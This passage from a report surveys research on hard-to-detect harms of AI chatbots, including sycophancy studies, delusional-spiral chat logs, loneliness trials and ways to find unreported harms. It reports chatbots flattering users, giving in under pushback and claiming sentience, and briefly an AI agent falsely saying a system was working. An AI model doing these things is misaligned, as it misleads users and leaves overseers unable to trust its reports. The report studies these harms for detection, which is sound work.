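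Most of these failures were poor answers, not harms of the kind Anthropic studied. For instance, the chatbot confidently stated something false or wrote a different sort of story from the one the user wanted. Many users also had little opportunity to object, since 63% of the conversations were a single message and reply. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no visible sign fell to 50%. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that an answer is wrong.

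Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the users' messages to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They stress that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user replied to the new answers. The fall itself seems more important. Users hadn't mentioned most of the old failures either, so companies must have removed many faults without hearing complaints about them in the conversations, which looks like joint improvement. Some faults became more common, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they had asked for in 28% of its replies, up from 17% in the originals, and the share of replies marked as malfunctions rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. The judge was also one of the newer models, so it may have missed faults that they share.

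### Logs from people who knew they had been harmed

Anthropic's team saw one conversation at a time and couldn't follow a user from one to the next. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the full logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Many joined the study through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person.

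More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship, which would have raised their scores on an engagement metric. It is hard to tell whether the affection lengthened the conversations, because people enjoying a long conversation may also be more likely to turn affectionate.

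These logs can't show how common such spirals are or what caused them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, which matters because ordinary conversations may also contain a lot of sycophancy. The sample consists of cases that someone eventually recognised as harmful. Users like those in Anthropic's data who went on believing what Claude had told them would have had no reason to volunteer.

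### Flattery under pressure

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) covers roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

An objection from a user is the most immediate pressure a chatbot faces. When users objected to what Claude had said, the rate of sycophancy was 18%, twice as high as when they didn't. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the grader counted giving in to a challenge as sycophancy, and Claude can give in only if someone challenges it. Still, Claude seems more likely to tell a man he is right if he keeps insisting that his partner is at fault.

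Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios about relationships for training its next models. It then tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, and had each new model continue as if it had written the flattery itself. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other personal subjects that the scenarios hadn't covered. Anthropic can't say how much the scenarios contributed, because many other things changed between the two models. If the scenarios did help, training against one form of sycophancy also reduced other forms, though these are all versions of one known fault. Anthropic chose relationships because it had counted the sycophantic conversations and found the most there. If it had relied on user ratings alone, it might not have tried to fix the problem.

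The test conversations came from people who had used the feedback button, and nobody contacted them afterwards. If Claude told someone to leave her husband, the transcript usually can't show whether she left, whether she would have left anyway, or what she thought of the advice a year later.

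## Trials and long-term studies of chatbot users

Chat logs rarely show what happens to users afterward, so researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months to find harms that appear only later. Several teams have done this with chatbot users. Most measured loneliness, because they could do so with a questionnaire, without asking people what they thought of their chatbot.

### Feeling better after fifteen minutes

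Chatbots seem to reduce loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and report how lonely they felt. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the result depended on the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot told to be useless made no difference, and one told to be helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness a little. One that was also friendly and empathetic reduced it about as much as talking to another person did. The result for the useless chatbot rules out the possibility that 15 minutes of typing is enough to make people feel less lonely.

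People also felt less lonely when they talked to a chatbot every day for a week. One participant said of a chatbot called Jessie, "the responses I get are perfect, to be honest". The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also analysed reviews of companion apps and found signs that the apps eased users' loneliness. But as Stanford Social Innovation Review notes, the experiments measured how lonely people felt at the time, over a day or a week.

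*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, by Li and colleagues, reports on a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day, some exchanged messages with a supportive chatbot, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% among those who used the chatbot, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The journal did as well as the chatbot. Li told 404 Media that people do report feeling better when researchers ask them right after a chat.

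These results don't show that the chatbot harmed anyone, but a student who messages a chatbot instead of a classmate reduces her loneliness by 2% when she could have reduced it by 9%. Like the buyer whose shopping assistant left out the cheapest seller, she is unlikely to notice what she missed, because she probably feels better after each chat and can't compare the chats with a friendship she never started.

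### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from OpenAI and MIT, randomly assigned each person a type of topic and one of three modes: text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal subject each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how history shaped modern technology.

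The March 2025 version reported that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than those who used text, and that personal topics made people slightly lonelier. An October revision replaced these claims with a finding of no significant effects of voice or topic.

The change may be explained by a weakness in the March figures, which compared people who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. People given text used it for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, and those given the engaging voice used it for 6.16. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was therefore using it more than average for that group, perhaps because she was lonely, while six minutes was about average for the engaging voice. Comparing those two people would make the voice seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

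The group with the engaging voice used the chatbot 42% longer than the text group but did not fare measurably worse. This suggests that greater engagement does not always do harm. However, the difference was less than two minutes a day for a month, which may be too little to matter.

The team did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum. Those who chose to use it more did worse on all four of the trial's measures, even after the team adjusted for their scores at the start. They were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, depended more on ChatGPT emotionally and used it more compulsively. These links were weak. In the March analysis, the coefficient for daily use was 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence, the largest of the four. The coefficient for initial loneliness was 0.88.

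Across the whole sample, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the decrease.

OpenAI also surveyed its own users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang et al., 2025) analysed 4,076 responses, 1,743 from very heavy users and 2,333 from a comparison group, and found that the two groups differed only slightly. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed the users who were doing worst. The paper also found that most of the users it sampled talked to ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small group of heavy users often showed emotion. A harm confined to that group would barely change the average across all users.

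### Why heavy users might be lonelier anyway

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had longer conversations were lonelier. This doesn't show that the conversations made them lonely, because the same pattern would appear if loneliness made people talk for longer.

Suppose 100 people all score 2.2 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and ChatGPT has no effect on any of them. Over the next month, 30 of them go through a break-up or lose a job. Their loneliness rises to 2.7, and they start talking to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heavy users are 0.5 points lonelier than the rest. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't change this gap, because everyone started at 2.2.

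ChatGPT could even be helping those 30 people. If the longer conversations lowered their loneliness by 0.2 points, the group would end the month at 2.5, still lonelier than everyone else. A researcher who compared heavy and light users would conclude that ChatGPT was harmful, even though it had reduced the heavy users' loneliness.

Researchers can separate these explanations by following people for longer to see which change comes first, or by randomly assigning some people to talk to a chatbot.

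### A year of surveys

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults about their loneliness and chatbot use four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. PsyPost reports that the sample included 2,149 adults from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

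The results depended on the measure of loneliness. People who started using chatbots more for company later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out harm, because a stable measure may be slow to pick up a real decline.

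Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call this a "spiral", since something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots. But he thinks the results suggest a feedback loop, and he compares chatbots to junk food, pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company.

Another well-known study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), questioned 1,131 American users of Character.AI and collected chat histories from 237 of them. It surveyed users only once, so it can't show whether their loneliness changed after they started using chatbots. Stanford University's publicity for the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), nevertheless says that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier after turning to chatbots for emotional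 support.

People who said they used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than other users (−0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves (−0.38) and those who used the chatbots more intensively (−0.31). But overall, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. People with fewer friends were more likely both to want companionship from a chatbot and to have low wellbeing, so it is hard to say how much the chatbots contributed to the gap.

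The study shows that a company would learn little by asking users what they want from a chatbot. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the donated chats, people sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Those who used the chatbots heavily at first tended to still be heavy users at the second survey. Earlier use had no significant direct link to later wellbeing, but it had small indirect links of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, because it predicted later use, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

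The team's explanation is that chatbot use replaces time with other people. At the second survey, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

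Nobody would complain about a loss that small, or even notice it. If the explanation is right, this is a diffuse harm that could still matter across millions of users. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so it is again uncertain which changed first. A man who becomes depressed may stop seeing his friends and start talking to a chatbot because he is at home. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample also did not take part in the second survey.

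### When researchers assign the conversations

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games on a phone or computer for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, Replika had made no significant difference to their loneliness or relationships on average. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, for better or worse.

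By far the largest trial found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). By the end, the group assigned to talk to AI was lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists both loneliness and real-life interactions as planned measures, so the team didn't choose these outcomes after seeing the data.

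However, Osmonbekov reports that the people assigned to talk to AI rated the conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did.

| Trial | People | Daily task | Compared with | Length | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 | Messages to a supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | Fell about 2%, as with the journal; fell about 9% with a fellow student |
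| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes with Replika | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes with ChatGPT | Other versions and topics | 4 weeks | No significant effect of version or topic |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | At least one personal conversation with any AI tool | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Rose |

The trials may not contradict one another. A sample of 12,365 can reveal effects far too small for a sample of 183 to detect, so the French result could be statistically significant without being large. The trials also compared chatbot use with different things. If ten minutes a day on a screen leaves less time for other people, word games would have the same effect as Replika, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

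The French control group had no daily task, so the harm might have come from thinking about personal problems every day rather than from the AI. Fréget suggests that the conversations may sometimes prolong brooding. A third group that wrote about its problems in a diary would help settle this. As in the Facebook studies, people also knew which group they were in, so some may have felt lonelier just because they expected to. Such expectations would explain the questionnaire answers more easily than the dinners.

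It is also uncertain whether the result applies to people who use chatbots this way by choice. Someone who already confides in an AI every night may get more from it than someone asked to by a researcher, but may also do it for much longer than 28 days.

Despite these doubts, the French trial is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can harm people without their realizing that it is the cause. A participant might have known that she was lonelier than a month earlier, but people get lonelier for many reasons, and her conversations with the chatbot were pleasant. Researchers found the effect only by comparing groups of thousands of people. A company relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

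The trial can't show whether public pressure has increased or reduced this harm, because it didn't compare chatbot versions from before and after the pressure. Researchers could repeat the trial with people randomly assigned to an older model or its replacement. If the newer model flattered people less but led them to eat dinner alone more often, that would be evidence of displacement.

### Advice about a quarrel

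Some harms that users don't report fall partly on other people. Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People advised by a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than people advised by a less sycophantic one. The first group also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

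*Science* published the research in March 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), the three experiments involved more than 2,400 people, and a single conversation made them surer that they had been right. The team also compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found the models 49% more likely to affirm what the user had done. For example, if people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60.

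Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' answers. The sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address that person's point of view. For example, the man who skipped his sister's wedding might get an answer that leaves out her point of view.

If he then doesn't apologise, some of the harm falls on his sister. She never sees the conversation, so she can't rate it. He might eventually work out that the advice was bad, but she has no reason to connect his silence with a chatbot.

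These experiments compared people who got different kinds of answer, so they give stronger evidence than Anthropic's chat logs about what would happen if a company selected models for users' approval. Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as higher quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that used any of these measures to choose between the two models would choose the one that left people less willing to reconcile after a conflict.

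The experiments measured only what people intended to do, and many people calm down after a day or two. In some conflicts the user is right, and a chatbot that talks him out of apologising may have helped him. The researchers found the effect across a broad range of people, so it doesn't seem to be limited to those who are vulnerable or unfamiliar with technology.

### Grief after an update

Making a chatbot less flattering or less intimate can also hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study led by De Freitas of 54,861 Reddit posts about two such changes. In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom felt that a partner had rejected them. The other change was OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August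 2025, which the company had announced in advance.

In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", as did about 15% of such ChatGPT posts.

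It is hard to tell from these percentages how many people were distressed. Suppose a forum normally has 100 posts a month, 13 of them negative. If 40 upset users each add one negative post, 53 of 140 posts are negative, or 38%. The rise would be the same whether those 40 people were most of Replika's users or a tiny fraction. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are also probably more attached to it than most users.

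Still, some of them were clearly suffering, and a safety measure had caused it. This harm came from removing a visible one, but it isn't displacement as defined earlier, because the people affected knew exactly what had hurt them and said so in public. The update may even have made heavy dependence on Replika easier to see, since a dependent user would previously have looked like a satisfied customer.

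The grief also suggests that such harms are harder to fix when found late. Among the 331 people in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up who were still using chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. If a company takes years to discover that an intimate chatbot is bad for some users, more users will have become attached by then. They will have more to lose from the correction and more reason to campaign against it, as some ChatGPT users did when GPT-5 arrived.

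These posts don't show how Replika's users were doing six months later. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better on average, but they had agreed to it and were paid, whereas Replika's users had no choice and no warning.

### Attachment, addiction and benefit

De Freitas told Boles that attachment to a chatbot can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, and that the danger is how exposed they become to a company's decisions. On this view, Replika's mistake was making the change so abruptly, and users' attachment to their chatbots was not a problem in itself.

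Claims that people are becoming addicted to chatbots also call for caution. Grief over an update is weak evidence of addiction, since people also grieve when a friend moves away. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the minimum. However, the participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot.

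The French participants became lonelier in a month, which is a harm even if none of them were addicted.

Many users say chatbots help them, and some are probably right. According to Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot programme used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, said such relief is "not nothing", though it can't replace human relationships.

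The effect of a chatbot may depend mainly on what it replaces. An evening's conversation with it might replace television for someone who lives alone and can't easily go out, but dinner with friends for someone who has them nearby. If half the participants in a trial gained and the other half lost by the same amount, the trial would find no effect on average, as Guingrich and Graziano did.

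## What complaints, incident reports and surveys can find

Trials that follow users for weeks are slow and expensive, so companies and regulators mostly wait for people to report harms. Medicine has collected such reports for decades. They work well for finding some side effects and poorly for others, and how much damage a side effect does has surprisingly little to do with whether it is found.

### Fifty rare cases and five hundred heart attacks

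Suppose a million people take a new drug for a year, and it gives 50 of them a liver disease so rare that a million people would normally have one case a year. A specialist who sees two such patients in a month, both on the drug, will probably suspect the drug and report it. She has a 98% chance of being right about any one patient, since the drug caused 50 of the 51 cases.

Another drug causes 500 heart attacks a year in a million people who would have had 10,000 anyway. It harms ten times as many people, but it raises the rate by only 5%. A family doctor with 400 patients on this drug would see about 21 heart attacks every five years instead of 20, too small a difference for her to notice. Her patients can't tell either, because the drug causes only about one in 21 of their heart attacks, and each patient can also point to his age, his smoking or his father's bad heart.

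Better reporting would not solve this. Even if doctors reported all 10,500 heart attacks, someone would have to know that the expected number was 10,000 and not 10,500. That is hard to know because people who take a drug are often older or sicker than people who don't. For the liver disease, 51 cases would look alarming even if the expected number were wrong by a factor of ten.

Some chatbot harms, like the liver disease, used to be rare. Hardly anyone believed that a computer program had chosen them for a mission, and someone who believes it now will probably mention the program. Loneliness, bad sleep and unresolved quarrels are more like heart attacks. They were common before chatbots existed, and everyone who has one of these problems can think of another cause.

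### How the risk of rofecoxib came to light

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. Many of the people who took it had arthritis and were old enough that a heart attack would not have seemed unusual. The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial testing whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Among about 8,000 patients, 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, which was the explanation Merck favoured.

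A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Merck ran it to find out whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, and enrolled about 2,600 people. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo, and the gap became clear only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

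Neither trial was designed mainly to study the heart. They revealed the risk because doctors running a trial record all serious illnesses, even those that seem unrelated to the drug. Rofecoxib also nearly doubled the risk in APPROVe. A trial would need more than 600,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5% rise in a year.

### What happened to Instagram users in the last seven days

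People often tell researchers about bad experiences they would never report. In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers ran a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who was then a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, took the results to the company's leaders.

Internal slides from Meta (2024), made public in a court case, contain the survey questions. The researchers asked each person about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or hadn't happened. They didn't need to know Meta's rules or find a reporting form. One question was whether other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves, which few users would think to report.

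The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* compares the answers with the prevalence figures Meta published for the third quarter of 2021. Prevalence is Meta's term for the share of content views that went to content breaking its rules.

| Experience in the last seven days | All users | Ages 13–15 | Meta's published prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw someone bullied | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.05–0.06% of views (bullying and harassment) |
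| Was bullied | 8.1% | 10.8% | Same figure |
| Saw self-harm or a threat of it | 6.7% | 8.4% | Less than 0.05% of views |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% | 13.0% | – |

Some of the gap arises because one figure counts views and the other counts people. If 0.055% of views are of bullying, a person who sees 600 posts in a week, or fewer than 90 a day, has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one that contains bullying. Both figures could therefore be true even if Meta and its users agreed on what bullying is. But a parent who reads that bullying makes up 0.05% of views would be unlikely to guess that a quarter of 13-year-olds see it every week.

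Meta and its users probably didn't agree on what counted as bullying, though. The survey's definition included insulting people and leaving them out. Béjar told the US Senate (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023) that when he worked at Facebook before 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers found most upsetting, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A moderator who sees a photo of a party can't know that it hurts the one girl in the class who wasn't invited.

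Béjar also told Meta's leaders that 51% of users had a bad experience each week, that 1% of those reported it, and that 2% of the reports got the content removed. On those figures, about one in every 10,000 users reports a bad experience and gets the content removed each week. However, the 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, which leave users with no offending post to report, so the 1% probably understates how often people report abuse.

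The survey had other weaknesses. An early analysis found that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted advances, but the researchers later revised the figure to 13%. About a third of respondents quit before the question about their age. Meta's spokesman pointed out that the survey did not define unwanted advances precisely, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition reported by Claims Journal (2026). These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13%, but they don't make prevalence a better guide to how many teenagers have such experiences, since people said that most unwanted advances came through direct messages, not posts.

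Béjar says Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter, who had received such messages. He says Mosseri asked for a meeting and Zuckerberg never replied. Meta says it values both kinds of measure and acts on both. But the Tennessee complaint quotes an employee who wrote in September 2021 that, to avoid leaks, only a "66-person secret group" could see the survey results. The state says Meta restricted access to its research as outside scrutiny grew. If so, public pressure made it harder for Meta's staff to learn about harms users weren't reporting.

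The survey could also have helped detect displacement. Instagram had withheld its recent well-being changes from some users, and the researchers surveyed them too. Compared with this group, people who got the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about their privacy. But the researchers asked the comparison group only about issues that an Instagram team was already working on, so the survey would not have shown whether the changes made a neglected problem worse.

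The list of issues came from what users had already told Instagram through reports, reviews and interviews, so it would not have included a harm that nobody had mentioned.

### Pooling reports about AI

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a problem, and that whoever collects the reports should look for patterns and act on them. Two American systems show how much the second step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but according to the paper, no new law or enforcement action is known to have resulted from them. Officials who run the national system for reporting vaccine side effects look for illnesses that are reported more often than expected, and have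 found several side effects this way.

Pooling works better when analysts also split the reports into groups. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, but only later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men. Suppose a million vaccinated people would normally have 300 cases and now have 360, a rise of 20%. If all 60 extra cases are among 100,000 young men who would normally have 20, their rate has quadrupled. An analyst who looked only at the total might dismiss the rise as chance. Analysts could similarly split reports about a chatbot by version, user age or conversation length.

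Pooling reports can also help people name a harm. The paper cites research in which people who tested algorithms were unsure whether what they had seen was harmful, partly because they didn't know what had happened to others. The women who met Carmita Wood at Cornell solved that problem by talking to one another. Chatbot users might solve it by filling out a form, if someone compared their answers.

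If a companion app let people write one sentence whenever something felt wrong, 200 people might write things like "it's a bit much" or "up too late again" in a month. Each sentence alone would be too vague for an engineer to act on. But somebody who read all 200 might notice that 120 came from people who had tried to say goodbye and then kept talking. Any 200 sentences will have something in common, so she would have to check how often satisfied users also keep talking after a goodbye. If they do so less often, she could name the pattern and add it to the form, where the next person who only felt that something was off could select it.

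No one has yet shown that this works for AI. The paper says public systems of the kind it proposes are not in mainstream use. Its closest precedents are a Mozilla project that collected YouTube recommendations people regretted, and FairFare, which collects ride-hailing drivers' pay. Mozilla found that people who didn't speak English were worst affected, which wasn't obvious beforehand. FairFare's figures influenced legislation, but the organisers of both projects already knew what they wanted to count.

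Social media collects complaints informally, and problems that make good jokes get more attention. Users' posts about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 spread quickly on Twitter. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation. Those posts led to magazine articles, but OpenAI had no quick fix like withdrawing an update. The paper suggests that long personal stories may also be less convincing evidence of a general fault than thousands of similar screenshots.

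### Sorting half a million Reddit posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for harms involving AI. The model selected 575,000 posts, summarised each one and listed the problems it described. It then merged similar problems and grouped the most common ones into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without an existing list of AI harms to start from.

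The expert list that the team used for comparison lacked some subcategories, including gig workers' complaints about the algorithms that set their pay and grief over a companion chatbot that a company had changed or discontinued. About 8,500 posts were about this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good.

Rowe and colleagues point out that the effects of these changes were visible in the posts within days. That is much faster than an academic review, but the model built its categories from all 18 months of posts at once. A harder test would be to run the system only on posts up to July 2025 and see whether it produced a category for grief as soon as the first complaints arrived. This harm also already had a name, although experts had overlooked it.

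The system makes a fair number of mistakes. When two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected, 15 were not about AI harms. They also checked 50 that it had rejected and found one that was about AI harms. The system rejected about five million posts, so if that rate held, it missed roughly 100,000.

A more basic problem is that the team told the model to reject any post that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool. This first step excludes a man who writes that he has grown apart from his friends but doesn't think to mention his chatbot. The team also left out comments, because its data covered them only partly. Comments are where other people would say that they share a poster's vague unease. When the model sorted the problems into categories, it worked from only the 20,000 most common of the 43,000, which left out the rarest and strangest.

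Users report some harms on Reddit only because they happened to check, and those who don't check may not know there is anything to report. An AI agent repeatedly told one user that his system was connected and working, but when he tested it, he found that the agent had never set it up.

### Better forms and audits by users

People might report more if the forms were better. Frik and colleagues reviewed existing forms, then designed a new one with eBay. Twenty-four eBay staff assessed existing forms, and 13 buyers and sellers tried a prototype. A test that small can reveal a confusing button, but it can't show whether the new form would uncover harms that the old ones missed.

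Béjar's experience at Facebook gives more reason to think that wording can help. His team asked teenagers who reported a post what was happening, how they felt and how strongly, in language it had tested with other teenagers. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82%, even though the final version had more questions and covered more kinds of problem. Béjar doesn't describe a controlled experiment, so other changes may have contributed, but the rise is large. His experience also suggests that a form can start with questions about feelings before people have to classify the problem, which should help anyone who can't yet say what is wrong.

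*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) proposes that people who use a chatbot that adapts to them should help decide what counts as harm as they use it. In one example, a user at first likes getting recommendations for food from her own culture, but starts to find them demeaning after she learns more about stereotyping. An outside auditor would see the same recommendation before and after, and only she could say when it began to bother her.

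Cha argues for this kind of audit but did not test one. Cha also warns that the work could fall mostly on people from minority groups, who would have to explain themselves repeatedly and give up more privacy to do so. *AI-Wrapped* (2026) describes a prototype that might reduce the work. It collects a person's conversations with chatbots, removes identifying details and gives her a summary of how she has used them. Someone who would never reread a year of chats might learn from the summary that half of them took place after midnight. But the summary covers only topics the designers chose, so she would not learn about patterns they had not thought to include.

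Cha limits the proposal to harms that users can identify themselves and that make them feel bad. That limit seems right for audits of this kind, but it excludes most harms that never lead to a complaint.

### What incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports drawn from news, industry and academic sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses language models to find incidents in the news, and has listed more than 17,000. These collections are useful for learning what has gone wrong at least once, but they are a poor guide to how often it goes wrong, because the number of entries depends on what journalists choose to cover. A chatbot that encourages a suicide will be in the news, while one that makes a million people slightly lonelier produces no single event for a reporter to write about.

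Research based on these databases can have the same bias. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI, found partly by searching the AI Incident Database for words like "protest" and "lawsuit". Individuals usually started a dispute when the harm was tangible and had clearly happened to them. Public-interest groups sometimes acted on diffuse harms that were hard to trace to anyone. These groups can pay for research and lawyers that no single user would pay for over a small loss, but someone still has to notice the harm first.

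### Harms that nobody reports

A user who enjoys a harmful conversation won't complain about it, though someone close to him might. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* therefore suggests accepting reports from friends and family, such as a woman whose partner has been hearing from a chatbot for two weeks that he is a "chosen one". Such reports could reveal dramatic changes. But if the chatbot has only made him more certain that he is right in every argument, she will probably think he is just stubborn and not report it.

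Other people notice the problem and blame themselves. Tennessee alleges that young users often told Meta they wanted to spend less time on Instagram but felt powerless to do so. A girl who thinks she lacks willpower has no reason to report the app. She could still answer a survey question about how many times last week she stayed on it longer than she meant to, because she wouldn't have to blame anyone. Factual questions like this can reach people who would never file a complaint, provided a researcher thinks of the right fact to ask about.

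Complaints, incident reports and surveys don't help much when the person affected doesn't know the relevant fact. A buyer whose shopping assistant left out the cheapest seller would truthfully say that the purchase went well. She could report the price she paid, but to detect the harm, a researcher would also have to find out what the other sellers were charging that day.

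## Ways to detect a harm before anyone can describe it

The buyer whose shopping assistant left out the cheapest seller can't report her loss, but it still affects how much she spends. Suppose the company kept a random 1% of shoppers on its previous assistant for a year, and they paid 3% less than everyone else for similar goods. The company would know that the new assistant was costing people money before anyone had worked out why.

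### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months or years and compare them with everyone else. To look for unnamed harms, it could compare broad outcomes such as sleep, friendships, skills and spending. It wouldn't need to guess what the new version was doing wrong, because different faults can have the same result. A chatbot might make people lose sleep by flattering them, worrying them or asking another question late at night, and a survey about sleep could detect the effect in all three cases.

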